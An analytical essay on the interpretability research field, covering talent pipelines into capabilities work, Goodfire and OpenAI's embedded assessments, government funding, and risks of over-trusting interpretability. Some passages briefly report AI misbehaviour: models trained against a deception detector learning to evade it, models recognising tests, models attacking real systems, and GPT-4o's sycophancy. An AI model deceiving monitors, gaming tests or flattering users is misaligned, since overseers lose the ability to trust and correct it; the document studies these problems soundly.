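Asking applicants about AI safety probably filters out people who have never thought about it. It works less well on ambitious applicants, who can learn what a good answer looks like. Even sincere answers only describe what a person wants at the time. Five years later, the same person may work on capabilities because they have a mortgage, like their manager and find the problem interesting.

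A deeper difficulty is that people can do capabilities research because they worry about AI risk. Kidd described one argument for this in the same interview. If a lab that cares about safety keeps its models nearly as good as the best, customers may accept slightly weaker performance in return for a safer product, and regulators can then demand the same of its competitors. Someone convinced by this could join a pretraining team for the sake of safety. Selecting for concern about risk would not keep such people out and might even favour them. Some people in the field argue that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously.

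MATS also seems to apply the safeguard less strictly than it once did. Someone who attended the summer 2023 cohort and a later one recalled having to take an online course in AI safety before the first but not the second. In January 2026, Kidd acknowledged that selection did not put much emphasis on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors did not necessarily want it, and said he thought this might be a weakness. According to an unsigned analysis of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows (MATS, 2026), some 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. For empirical research, the programme ranked applicants on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. It separately scored how they thought their work would help, and used that score as a quick screen.

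People in the field disagree about whether fellowships should select for skill or for motives. Those who favour skill argue that a person can do useful safety work without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, as when a good programmer builds research software out of professional pride. They also say that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and need people who can run difficult experiments. Their opponents reply that a fellowship can't control what people do after they leave. They argue that fellows without a strong reason to stay in safety research will tend to follow money and status, so selecting for motives is the best way for a programme to influence what they do next.

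Both sides can be right, because they are judging different things. A mentor needs someone who can finish a project in three months and loses little if that person changes field two years later. MATS is supposed to care about the whole career, so it has more reason than its mentors to consider motives. Leaving selection largely to mentors will therefore tend to favour skill over motives.

MATS could test whether its safeguard works, since it has fellows' applications and can find out where the fellows went. The test would be whether fellows who wrote convincingly about risk were less likely to be in capabilities research several years later than equally skilled fellows who did not. In September 2026 MATS advertised for someone to build a reliable record of fellows' careers. It wrote in the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative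 than it should be", and asked for estimates of counterfactual impact instead of raw counts. If the new record includes each fellow's research area, MATS could also use it to calculate the first leakage rate for interpretability alone.

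## What AI developers and startups gain in hiring

A frontier lab can gain from having an interpretability team even if nobody on it moves to capabilities research. If the hypothetical physicist's two friends from graduate school followed her to the lab and went straight into pretraining, the lab would have gained both hires through its interpretability team. A leakage rate would not include them, because they had never worked in safety research.

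### Three effects on a lab's staff

Some people will work at a lab only if they can do interpretability there, and others prefer a company that takes the subject seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Olah had pursued this research at Google and then at OpenAI. When Amodei, Olah and others left to start Anthropic, they made it central to the company's direction. It's unclear how many people joined Anthropic for that reason, but anyone who wanted to keep working with Olah had to go there.

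Once a lab has hired such people, it can also move them to other teams. Managers there can ask a colleague how good these researchers are, and the researchers already know the lab's code. The physicist changed teams in a reorganisation, whereas finding an outsider who understood attention heads as well might have taken months. An engineer can also move from pretraining to interpretability, which adds to safety research, and fellowship records would miss that too.

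An interpretability team also puts people who worry about AI risk close to decisions about training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) described how Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year, from concentrating on a long-term effort to explain models completely to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour during training and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. It also investigates why models have done things they shouldn't have, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. One reason for the shift was that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning, so supervisors learn less from reading what it writes.

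Interpretability researchers at a lab should hear about problems early, and they can explain them to decision-makers. But this access doesn't give them authority over the decisions, so the lab can listen to their concerns and proceed anyway.

An interpretability team's effect on its lab's reputation could bring more people into capabilities work than the transfers that critics tend to worry about. Suppose a lab has 40 interpretability researchers and 5% of them, or two people, move to capabilities teams each year. If the lab also hires 500 people a year for capabilities work, and 1% of them would not have joined without its interpretability research, that adds five more. Both percentages are invented, but there are so many more recruits than interpretability researchers that reputation could have the larger effect even if it rarely changes a recruit's decision.

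If those five people would otherwise have joined a competitor, they would have done much the same work there, and the interpretability team has only affected which lab is ahead. People who think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals may welcome that, but those who think a closer race makes every lab hurry may not. If the five would otherwise have stayed in physics or finance, capabilities research as a whole has grown.

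### The argument over Anthropic's motives

In the 2023 exchange in which Murfet defended publication, other participants argued about what Anthropic wanted from its interpretability team. One thought that researchers who don't set out to advance capabilities needn't worry much about advancing them by accident. A critic replied that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. The first participant saw no reason to treat the company as a single agent, since some of its staff were working directly on capabilities but the interpretability team was not.

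The critic guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities work, having found it more reliable to judge the intentions of whole organisations than of teams within them. Another participant would have been somewhat surprised if managers were setting the team's research directions or performance targets with that in mind. This participant thought it more likely that the team chose its own research almost freely, and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture.

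The critic then described a milder pressure. Researchers want their work to excite the people around them, and at an AI company those people are most excited by more capable models. The critic did not think this was the main influence on the team, but expected it to be substantial. Someone else suggested that the team would be delighted to make models much better understood without making them smarter, but that the company had probably also considered the possible benefit to capabilities. This person didn't mind, as long as the interpretability researchers had some power in the relationship and good reason to expect their results to be used responsibly.

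Recruitment came up only in passing, as a way the team might help capabilities work without supplying technical insight. It deserved more attention because it could have this effect even if the team was under no pressure. Freedom to choose their own research attracts good scientists to a company, so if the team had as much freedom as its defenders believed, the critic's claim about pressure would be weaker, but the team would be a better recruiting tool.

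The participants were mostly guessing about how companies work, but two later statements from Anthropic provide some evidence. In 2025 Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions. Amodei added that competitors who disliked this prospect should invest more in interpretability themselves. So Anthropic's leadership expected the work to pay, though in this case by making models easier to explain rather than more powerful.

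The change Lindsey described also fits the critic's milder claim, since the team moved towards work that the rest of the company needed soon. But the company needed help with safety. The critic was probably right that a team's surroundings influence its research, and wrong to assume that they would always push it towards capabilities. Safety and capabilities can be hard to separate even here, because a lab that can find and fix misbehaviour quickly can also release its models sooner.

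### Whether Olah's writing makes better engineers

The same critic argued that someone trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible would do a good deal of interpretability research and would want to hire Olah. University machine learning courses often assign Olah's work, which the critic took as a sign that people think it makes students better engineers. The critic considered this work more promising for building advanced AI quickly than at least 95% of academic machine learning research.

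An opponent thought that the use of Olah's articles in courses does not show that they help engineers, because most of these courses do not aim to produce good engineers and lecturers choose the articles for being interesting and well presented. Courses also often include a proof that backpropagation (the method for calculating how to adjust each of a network's numbers) is correct, which is little use to a working engineer. The opponent expected engineers to recommend reading about debugging, software libraries and how to deal with computers.

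The critic and the opponent discussed a bet on which readings good engineers would mention most often in a survey. The opponent put the odds at about four to one that none of Olah's interpretability articles would be in the top ten. The critic wanted odds of two to one to bet that at least one would be, and admitted that the top ten was a high bar. The opponent's odds imply about a 20% chance that an Olah article would make the top ten, and the critic's imply a chance between a third and a half. Both therefore thought Olah would probably miss the top ten, and their views were closer than their arguments suggested. They may have disagreed more about the top hundred, where the opponent had no firm view.

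Another participant asked which articles the critic had in mind. This participant thought that the articles on image models had not improved those models, and that the articles on recurrent networks mattered little once transformers had replaced those networks. The article on backpropagation was useful to engineers, but a Stanford course had a similar explanation. The critic replied that general ideas from the image articles had carried over to language models. Researchers now often describe a language model as building complex concepts out of simple ones, much as an image model combines edges into shapes.

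The opponent had the better argument about engineering. A general picture of how networks represent concepts might help someone decide what to try, but an engineer spends much of the day on problems it doesn't address. This disagreement hardly matters for recruitment, because students who enjoy an article on a reading list may want to work with its author whether or not it taught them anything useful. If they are already good engineers, the author's employer benefits.

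### How many researchers need a lab

Labs can gain in these ways only if interpretability researchers want to work for them. The sizes of the labs' interpretability teams are hard to establish. McAleese's 2025 estimate of 40 people at Anthropic covered all of its safety staff, and there seem to be no public figures for the size of its interpretability team in 2026. More than 600 people attended the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop, so most people in the field probably work elsewhere.

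In the 2025 essay, Amodei encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and called for many more academics and independent researchers to take it up. Like Olah, Amodei thought the field would especially suit neuroscientists, and suggested that they might apply some of what they learned to brains. He also mentioned that Anthropic, where he is chief executive, had openings for research scientists and research engineers, so neuroscientists persuaded by the essay could apply there.

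Kidd observed that most interpretability research can use older or openly available models, which suggests that newcomers need not go to a lab. Amodei agreed that much of the work doesn't require huge computing resources. Outsiders can also work on quite large systems. In February 2026, engineers at Goodfire, the interpretability startup, described how they recorded the internal activity of a model with a trillion parameters. In September, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with the data and methods behind them, described how Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

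This argument is stronger for basic research than for the work Anthropic's team has now taken up. An outsider can study how transformers store facts without access to a frontier model. But catching misbehaviour while Anthropic's next model is being trained requires access to that model before its release, which usually means working at Anthropic. If other teams follow Anthropic's, interpretability could lead more people to join labs than it did when Kidd made the point in January 2026.

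### Goodfire and what it sells

A startup gives researchers another place to work. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, reports that two of Goodfire's founders, Eric Ho and a colleague named Balsam, left an earlier startup in 2023 because they thought reducing AI risk was the most important problem. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

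Goodfire said it had recruited from frontier labs and leading universities. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist and co-founder, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. Other employees had left startups and nonprofits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold. Interpretability can therefore draw people out of labs as well as into them. Someone who would otherwise have done interpretability at Google DeepMind still works on it at Goodfire, but for different funders who want different things from the work.

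Goodfire sells what it calls a "model design environment", a set of tools for examining a model and its training data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. In one project, Goodfire used interpretability during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score, to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. In another, it studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Ho presented interpretability as basic infrastructure for debugging, safety and customisation.

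It's hard to say whether a company like Goodfire pulls researchers towards safety or capabilities. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer to rely on and a better product. Goodfire's Alzheimer's work isn't safety research and doesn't make general-purpose models more capable, but it takes up the time of people who could work on either. In June 2026 Goodfire published research on predicting what a model will learn from its training data, on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, and on why larger models learn more. The research on detecting test awareness is clearly useful for safety, while the research on larger models could help people build better models. A more reliable prediction is that Goodfire's researchers will spend more of their time changing models and less of it explaining them, because customers will usually pay more to have a problem fixed than to have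 its cause explained. Goodfire said in February that it was starting to put more effort into training.

### Objections to Goodfire's work on training

Other safety researchers objected to the change of emphasis. Suppose a detector goes off whenever a model is about to deceive someone. Researchers could use it only to check the finished model, or they could use it in training and penalise the model each time it goes off. The penalties might make the model honest, or they might teach it to deceive people in ways the detector misses, so that a deceptive model passes the check. One critic described Goodfire as a company whose whole business was measuring misalignment and training against the measurement, and expected the company to make interpretability harder overall.

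Amodei had given a similar warning in a 2025 essay. He wrote that interpretability should work like a hidden exam for a model, and that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on its results. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, which illustrates how easily a safety-minded investor can end up supporting work close to what it has warned against.

McGrath argued in a February 2026 essay for Goodfire that developers currently treat training as "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket" because they can't predict in any detail what a model will learn. Goodfire's approach separates each change that training would make to a model into parts with recognisable meanings, then selects which parts to apply. This puts less direct pressure on the model to fool a detector, which may avoid some of the danger, but even a sympathetic commentator was unsure whether the difference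 was enough. McGrath said the technique should not be used in a risky frontier training run until somebody had a strong solution to this problem.

In the discussion that followed, the critic supported research into how large the danger was, but doubted that a company under commercial pressure was the best place for it. The critic also suspected that frontier labs would become Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this highly unlikely, because a lab would want exclusive rights and have every reason to copy the technique and cut Goodfire out. But McGrath would not rule out selling to them, since monitoring tools for finished models seemed almost certainly harmless, and some techniques might be good for alignment while making models slightly more capable. McGrath promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

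The critic replied that a lab was more likely to buy the whole company. Nine months later, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. The acquisition would have brought back Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, whose work particularly interested Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

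Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The critic had correctly predicted that a lab would want to buy Goodfire, but Goodfire's refusal of at least four times its February valuation is good evidence that its founders were not simply waiting for such an offer. Its investors may be less patient. If Goodfire ever accepts an offer, surveys of career choices will have missed that people who joined it partly to avoid working at a frontier lab would end up working at one.

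Objections from Goodfire's staff would be more informative than those of outsiders, but they may be harder to make in public. The critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of which were themselves secret. McGrath replied that these were no longer part of the company's standard paperwork, and accepted that the matter was a reason to trust Goodfire less. Silence from people who signed such agreements would be weak evidence that they had no complaints.

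interpret ai is far more capabilities-minded than Goodfire. It says openly that it wants to bring interpretability to capabilities research, and describes the work done under the safety agenda as abstract and useless in itself. It reports merging models more efficiently with sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, which it took from an Anthropic paper. Its members list experience at Meta and at trading firms such as Jane Street and Citadel, so they don't seem to be safety researchers who moved to capabilities work. They learned the methods without passing through the safety community, so a leakage rate would not count them. However, the group is so far only a small addition to capabilities research, as it had four contributors, was still seeking venture capital and was not hiring.

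### The same people as outside assessors

In November 2026 Goodfire got a role inside OpenAI without being bought. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed to let Goodfire and three other outside organisations examine its safety work from within. The other three were Transluce, a nonprofit that has also done interpretability research, and METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

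These arrangements give researchers another way to get access to unreleased models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring. They will have access to at least one internal model and to the models' unedited written reasoning. Much of this work involves reading what models write rather than examining their internal workings, so it isn't strictly interpretability, but it requires many of the same skills.

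Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff, can ask for redactions, and can prevent Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepted these limits and said that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

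Goodfire's assignment, by contrast, is mainly "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quoted. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was happy for OpenAI to have more help with interpretability. That seems fair. An outsider who reports a fault in a training run to the developer may make the model safer, but does little to help the public judge whether the developer is being careful. Debugging may also make the model more capable, so this job, too, is hard to classify as purely safety or capabilities research.

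Other safety researchers criticised the whole programme as too narrow. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thought these conversations were important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

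The programme is also small. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. A few capable outsiders might still find something that a much larger internal team had overlooked or had reasons to ignore. They can do this only if enough skilled people choose to work outside the labs, and interpretability helps by training people who can examine a model without relying on its developer's account.

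OpenAI could recruit some of the assessors, since its staff will see them at work for weeks or months. Its rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which organisations often use to delay moves between an assessor and the company it has assessed. If the delay is short, a successful assessment could also help OpenAI decide whom to hire.

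## How interpretability gives safety research standing

Few companies would let outsiders examine their models if they didn't consider the outsiders' field serious research. Until quite recently, most academics had similar doubts about AI safety. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". But Saphra also said that safety research had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

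Interpretability may have helped to change their minds, because it looks like ordinary science. Suppose the hypothetical physicist's old department lets a student write a thesis on attention heads. The student can publish the chapters at conferences, and those papers can lead to a university post. The new lecturer then teaches a course and supervises students, who can enter the field without unusual career risk. A fellowship such as MATS trains people faster but depends on donors, whereas a university may employ a lecturer for thirty years.

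Standing also brings in public money. Officials who can't judge a research proposal can still check whether the applicants have published in the usual places and won grants before. In June 2026 the University of Colorado Boulder was looking for staff to take part in AI Forge, a US government programme for research on interpretability and related subjects. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gave them 250 words to demonstrate their expertise and suggested mentioning funded projects and major publications. Someone who had posted equally good work only on a forum would have had fewer credentials to mention.

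### The case for publishing

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, set out the benefits and dangers of publishing interpretability research. Chan recalled in *Interpretability externalities case study* that they did so partly because people in AI safety were worried about the H3 paper.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that publication gave people and organisations legitimacy. Newcomers could use papers to show employers their skills, academics needed papers for their careers, and an organisation with a publication record would find it easier to deal with funders. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought publication helped build the movement, because people outside AI safety who kept seeing interpretability papers at machine learning conferences would learn that the field existed, and some might take it up. Interpretability seemed especially suitable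 for this because it was less speculative than other safety research and overlapped with subjects academics already studied.

They recommended showing findings with high potential for capabilities research to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. But the readers who can give the field standing are mostly the ones they worried about. A private document reaches only people its authors trust, so it earns no credit with anyone else. Universities usually don't count even an excellent forum post as research. A conference paper earns the most credit with academics, but it also reaches many readers who care more about making models capable than about making them safe.

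Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to account for most of the harm and most of the benefit. Cautious researchers would be most inclined to withhold those findings while still publishing routine papers. This could hurt the field's standing, because people tend to respect a field for its most important discoveries. The finding that the H3 designers used, for example, is also one of the best known in interpretability.

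### Whose respect the field wins

In the discussion that followed, James Payor thought that seeking prestige from people who work on capabilities was "drinking from a poisoned well", because they would give the most prestige to the work that helped them most. Payor admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, and would have preferred researchers to share such work only within their own group or with people they trusted. Payor acknowledged that not much had happened yet in either direction.

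Two years later, Potts (2025), a supporter of interpretability, unintentionally gave this objection some force in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts wrote that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. To win over more colleagues, Potts recommended deeper theory and the study of problems that people care about, but also more concrete successes in improving models. Potts listed H3, the design that had alarmed people in AI safety, among the existing successes, and so used it as evidence that interpretability deserved respect.

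Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who mentors MATS fellows, also worried about what the field would reward. Nanda wrote in a contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 discussion that it would be sad if pushing hard to make models better became high-status work in interpretability. Nanda thought that what interpretability researchers chose to work on and admire mattered more than rules about publication, because research that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. Nanda wanted a large field that prized scientific understanding, and accepted that this meant including academics who were excited about capabilities.

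This answer works best in a small field, where a few respected people can strongly influence its tastes. The field is now much larger, and conference reviewers, employers and funding agencies also influence which work people admire. The academics Murfet wanted to recruit would probably weaken the safety community's influence over tastes as well as over publication.

Nanda also distinguished between direct and indirect effects on capabilities. Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models without adding to anyone's understanding of them. But worrying about indirect acceleration, through field-building or basic insights that others might build on, was in Nanda's view "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile", and newcomers in particular did it far too much.

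That is good advice for someone choosing a project. A student's first paper is very unlikely to affect the pace of capabilities research, so a month spent worrying about it is wasted. A funder deciding whether to pay for 200 such students has more reason to consider these effects, because effects too small to notice in one career could add up. The difficulty of measuring them isn't evidence that they are small. Nanda's warning still applies to a funder who won't act without a precise answer, since waiting also has consequences.

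### Recognition from governments

Amodei addressed governments as well as researchers in the April 2025 essay. He compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scanner that could reveal a wide range of faults in a model, and bet strongly that the field would reach that goal within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He opposed mandating the tests themselves at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

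In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* included a section on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood". Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) quoted this passage and complained that the plan ignored how much worse the problem could become. *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, listed interpretability among the areas that might need more federal involvement and quoted an Anthropic blog post to explain why. In these cases, at least, interest in interpretability had spread well beyond people who worry about AI catastrophe.

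Funding began to follow in 2026. The Action Plan had directed DARPA, the US military's research agency, to set up a programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) described 15 research challenges for universities, five of them in interpretability. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had helped choose the challenges. One is to develop methods that let people predict and audit a model's behaviour from the internal mechanisms that cause it. Another is to find ways to trace why an AI agent took a particular series of actions.

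*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice posted on the forum LessWrong, gave project sizes of $750,000 to $3 million or more. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the first round allowed up to $1.5 million per project, which could cover student stipends, postdocs' salaries and release from teaching. The programme's website, which GovSignals runs, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

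Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. Each institution may submit one proposal per round, with a letter of endorsement from its administration, and other organisations can take part mainly as partners. Interpretability researchers with university posts can therefore apply for money that independent researchers can't, which is the sort of advantage Hobbhahn and Chan expected legitimacy to bring. However, each award lasts only 12 months, so a supervisor can't count on one to pay for a whole doctorate.

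The officials support interpretability for different reasons than most safety researchers do. When DARPA announced the programme, it suggested that the research could help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director of the NSF, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" to benefit national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar appeal in its title. Payor's objection applies to governments too, since they will tend to reward the interpretability research that helps them use AI.

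Government money may also make it harder to follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice. AI Forge expects projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences. A team that discovered something dangerous could presumably ask for an exception, but it could not plan to share its findings only with people it trusted.

### Whether other safety research benefits

AI Forge is fairly good evidence that governments will also support safety research outside interpretability. Five of its challenges concern AI control, which DARPA defines more broadly than safety researchers usually do, as building systems that reliably do what people intend. Many of the problems it describes are familiar from AI safety, including models that pursue a different goal from the one their developers intended, agents that do well on a test because they have recognised it as a test, and automated scientists that might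 go rogue. Transformer had reported that federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, so this is a considerable change.

Interpretability may not have caused this, since the Action Plan named all three subjects together and a military that wants to use AI agents has its own reasons to keep them under control. Officials can also support research on making AI reliable more easily than they can accept arguments for slowing its development, so interpretability's standing may not help people who make those arguments.

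In universities, the name has spread further than the concern about risk. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models in much the same way. The older one belonged to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It held its first dedicated workshop in 2018, and the field's main association gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. The newer one turned to language models around 2021, when Olah's group moved on from image models. Many people in the newer community came from other subjects because they thought AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and many researchers in the older community didn't know they existed.

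When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, members of the older community complained that they were reinventing existing methods. But charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for the newcomers' field, mechanistic interpretability, and many students wanted to work on it. Researchers from the older community increasingly described their own work as mechanistic.

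A supervisor could adopt this label without changing their methods or their opinion of AI risk. Some of the field's apparent growth is therefore a change of name, and counting such a supervisor as a recruit to safety research gives interpretability too much credit. Interpretability would also have had some academic standing without the safety community, because the older community had a popular workshop and its own conference track before most safety researchers took up language models.

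Connections with safety research may even hold interpretability back. Potts advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety", having found no safety success to point to. OpenAI's GPT-4o had recently become extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People discovered this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had traced the problem to a circuit. Potts wrote this in August 2025, and Lindsey has since described work at Anthropic that comes closer to such a success, including investigations into why models attacked real systems. But if researchers follow Potts's advice, interpretability will gain respect partly by distancing itself from safety.

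### False reassurance

A respected method can do harm if people trust it more than they should. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a scan of its internal workings detects 60% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%. A regulator who thinks the scan detects 95% of dangerous models would calculate 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%.

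The scan provided real information, but the regulator now believes the remaining risk is about an eighth of its true size. If the developer then skips other tests that would have caught most of the remaining dangerous models, the public could be worse off than if nobody had invented the scan. These figures are made up, and the real detection rate is hard to establish because researchers usually don't know in advance what is wrong with a model.

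One way to estimate how useful interpretability is would be to plant a flaw in a model and see which teams find it. Amodei described an experiment in which one team did this and several others investigated. More than one found the flaw, some making good use of interpretability tools. Such tests are valuable, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, especially one the model has learned to hide.

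A wrong explanation can also be convincing. Researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is completely known. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works. DARPA warned that automated explanations of AI systems could be "fluent but unfaithful" and lead to dangerous over-trust, and asked researchers to combine them with continuous checking.

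Amodei's comparison with an MRI scanner may encourage too much trust, because doctors have learned over decades what their scans miss. Amodei called the technique nascent and described the scanner as something to aim for, but people who remember the comparison may forget that he said so.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argued that interpretability findings are underused in medical AI and autonomous systems because nobody can certify that they are valid. They cited two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. The people responsible for medical AI are probably right to hold back until researchers can settle such disagreements, but a lab eager to release a model has more reason to accept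 a reassuring explanation.

### When a celebrated method disappoints

Interpretability has had several disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer, were once the dominant method in image research, but researchers grew sceptical of them. Probes are small models trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained network, until researchers designed better experiments. Anthropic's promising results in 2023 prompted a rush of new work on sparse autoencoders, but enthusiasm for them has since declined.

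Researchers still use versions of all three methods, and a science that never abandoned an idea would be more worrying. But outsiders who have heard a method praised may mistake its failure for the field's. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. In the same article, Transformer also reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area.

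Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that alignment researchers might turn against mechanistic interpretability, and that many people and some generous funding could then leave the field. They expected others to carry on out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use. The supervisors who adopted the label without sharing the concern about AI risk would probably stay.

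If interpretability failed, the damage to other safety research would depend on how much that research had relied on interpretability's reputation. An official who agreed to fund AI control because interpretability seemed promising might cut funding for both. A computer scientist who never thought of interpretability as safety research would have no reason to think less of the rest of the field.

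Public deadlines make disappointment more likely. People will soon be able to judge whether Anthropic has met its 2027 target, and AI Forge projects have to demonstrate results to their sponsors after a year. Lan and colleagues proposed a shared platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and trace which other claims depended on a doubtful one. At first the platform would probably make the field look less reliable, because more of its mistakes would be visible. But researchers would be less likely to spend years building on a weak result, and officials would be less likely to rely on one before learning that it had failed.

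## How shared tools change who can do the work

Researchers can catch each other's mistakes only if they can repeat each other's experiments. In interpretability, they often repeat them with free software that others in the field wrote. This software has also made it much easier for outsiders to start doing interpretability research.

### Changing "truth" to "lie"

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what such software does. A researcher loads Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters that anyone can download, and gives it the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". Each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and the later layers build on them. The researcher can record these and see that the model is about to continue with "truth". When she runs the sentence again but sets three of the numbers in a middle layer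 to 10 before the model uses them, it continues with "lie" instead.

To decide which numbers to change, she might record the activations for many sentences that have some property and many that lack it, then look for the numbers that differ most between the two groups. If changing those numbers changes the output, they can affect it. This doesn't prove that the model normally uses them that way, since a value of 10 may be far outside their usual range.

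Programmers can do all this with PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, by writing a short function that interrupts the model at a chosen point. NNsight, a library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built on PyTorch, cuts the intervention from six lines of code to three. The difference is small for one experiment, but it adds up over a project, which may need hundreds.

### What each tool saves a beginner

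TransformerLens gives different models the same labelled points at which a researcher can record or change activations, so code written for one model usually works on another. Its developers used to rewrite every new type of model inside the library, and they fell behind the models people wanted to study. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a version that keeps the original model and adds a thin layer on top. It works with 48 model designs and some 9,000 models, while the previous major version supported about two dozen model families at release.

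A student with a laptop still can't load the largest models. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which says it has a US National Science Foundation grant, keeps large models running on shared machines and lets many people experiment on the same copy. A user writes the experiment in NNsight, changes one setting and sends it to NDIF.

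Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had evidence that researchers needed shared tools. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. They suspected that cost and engineering were keeping researchers from using much better models, which were available to download by then.

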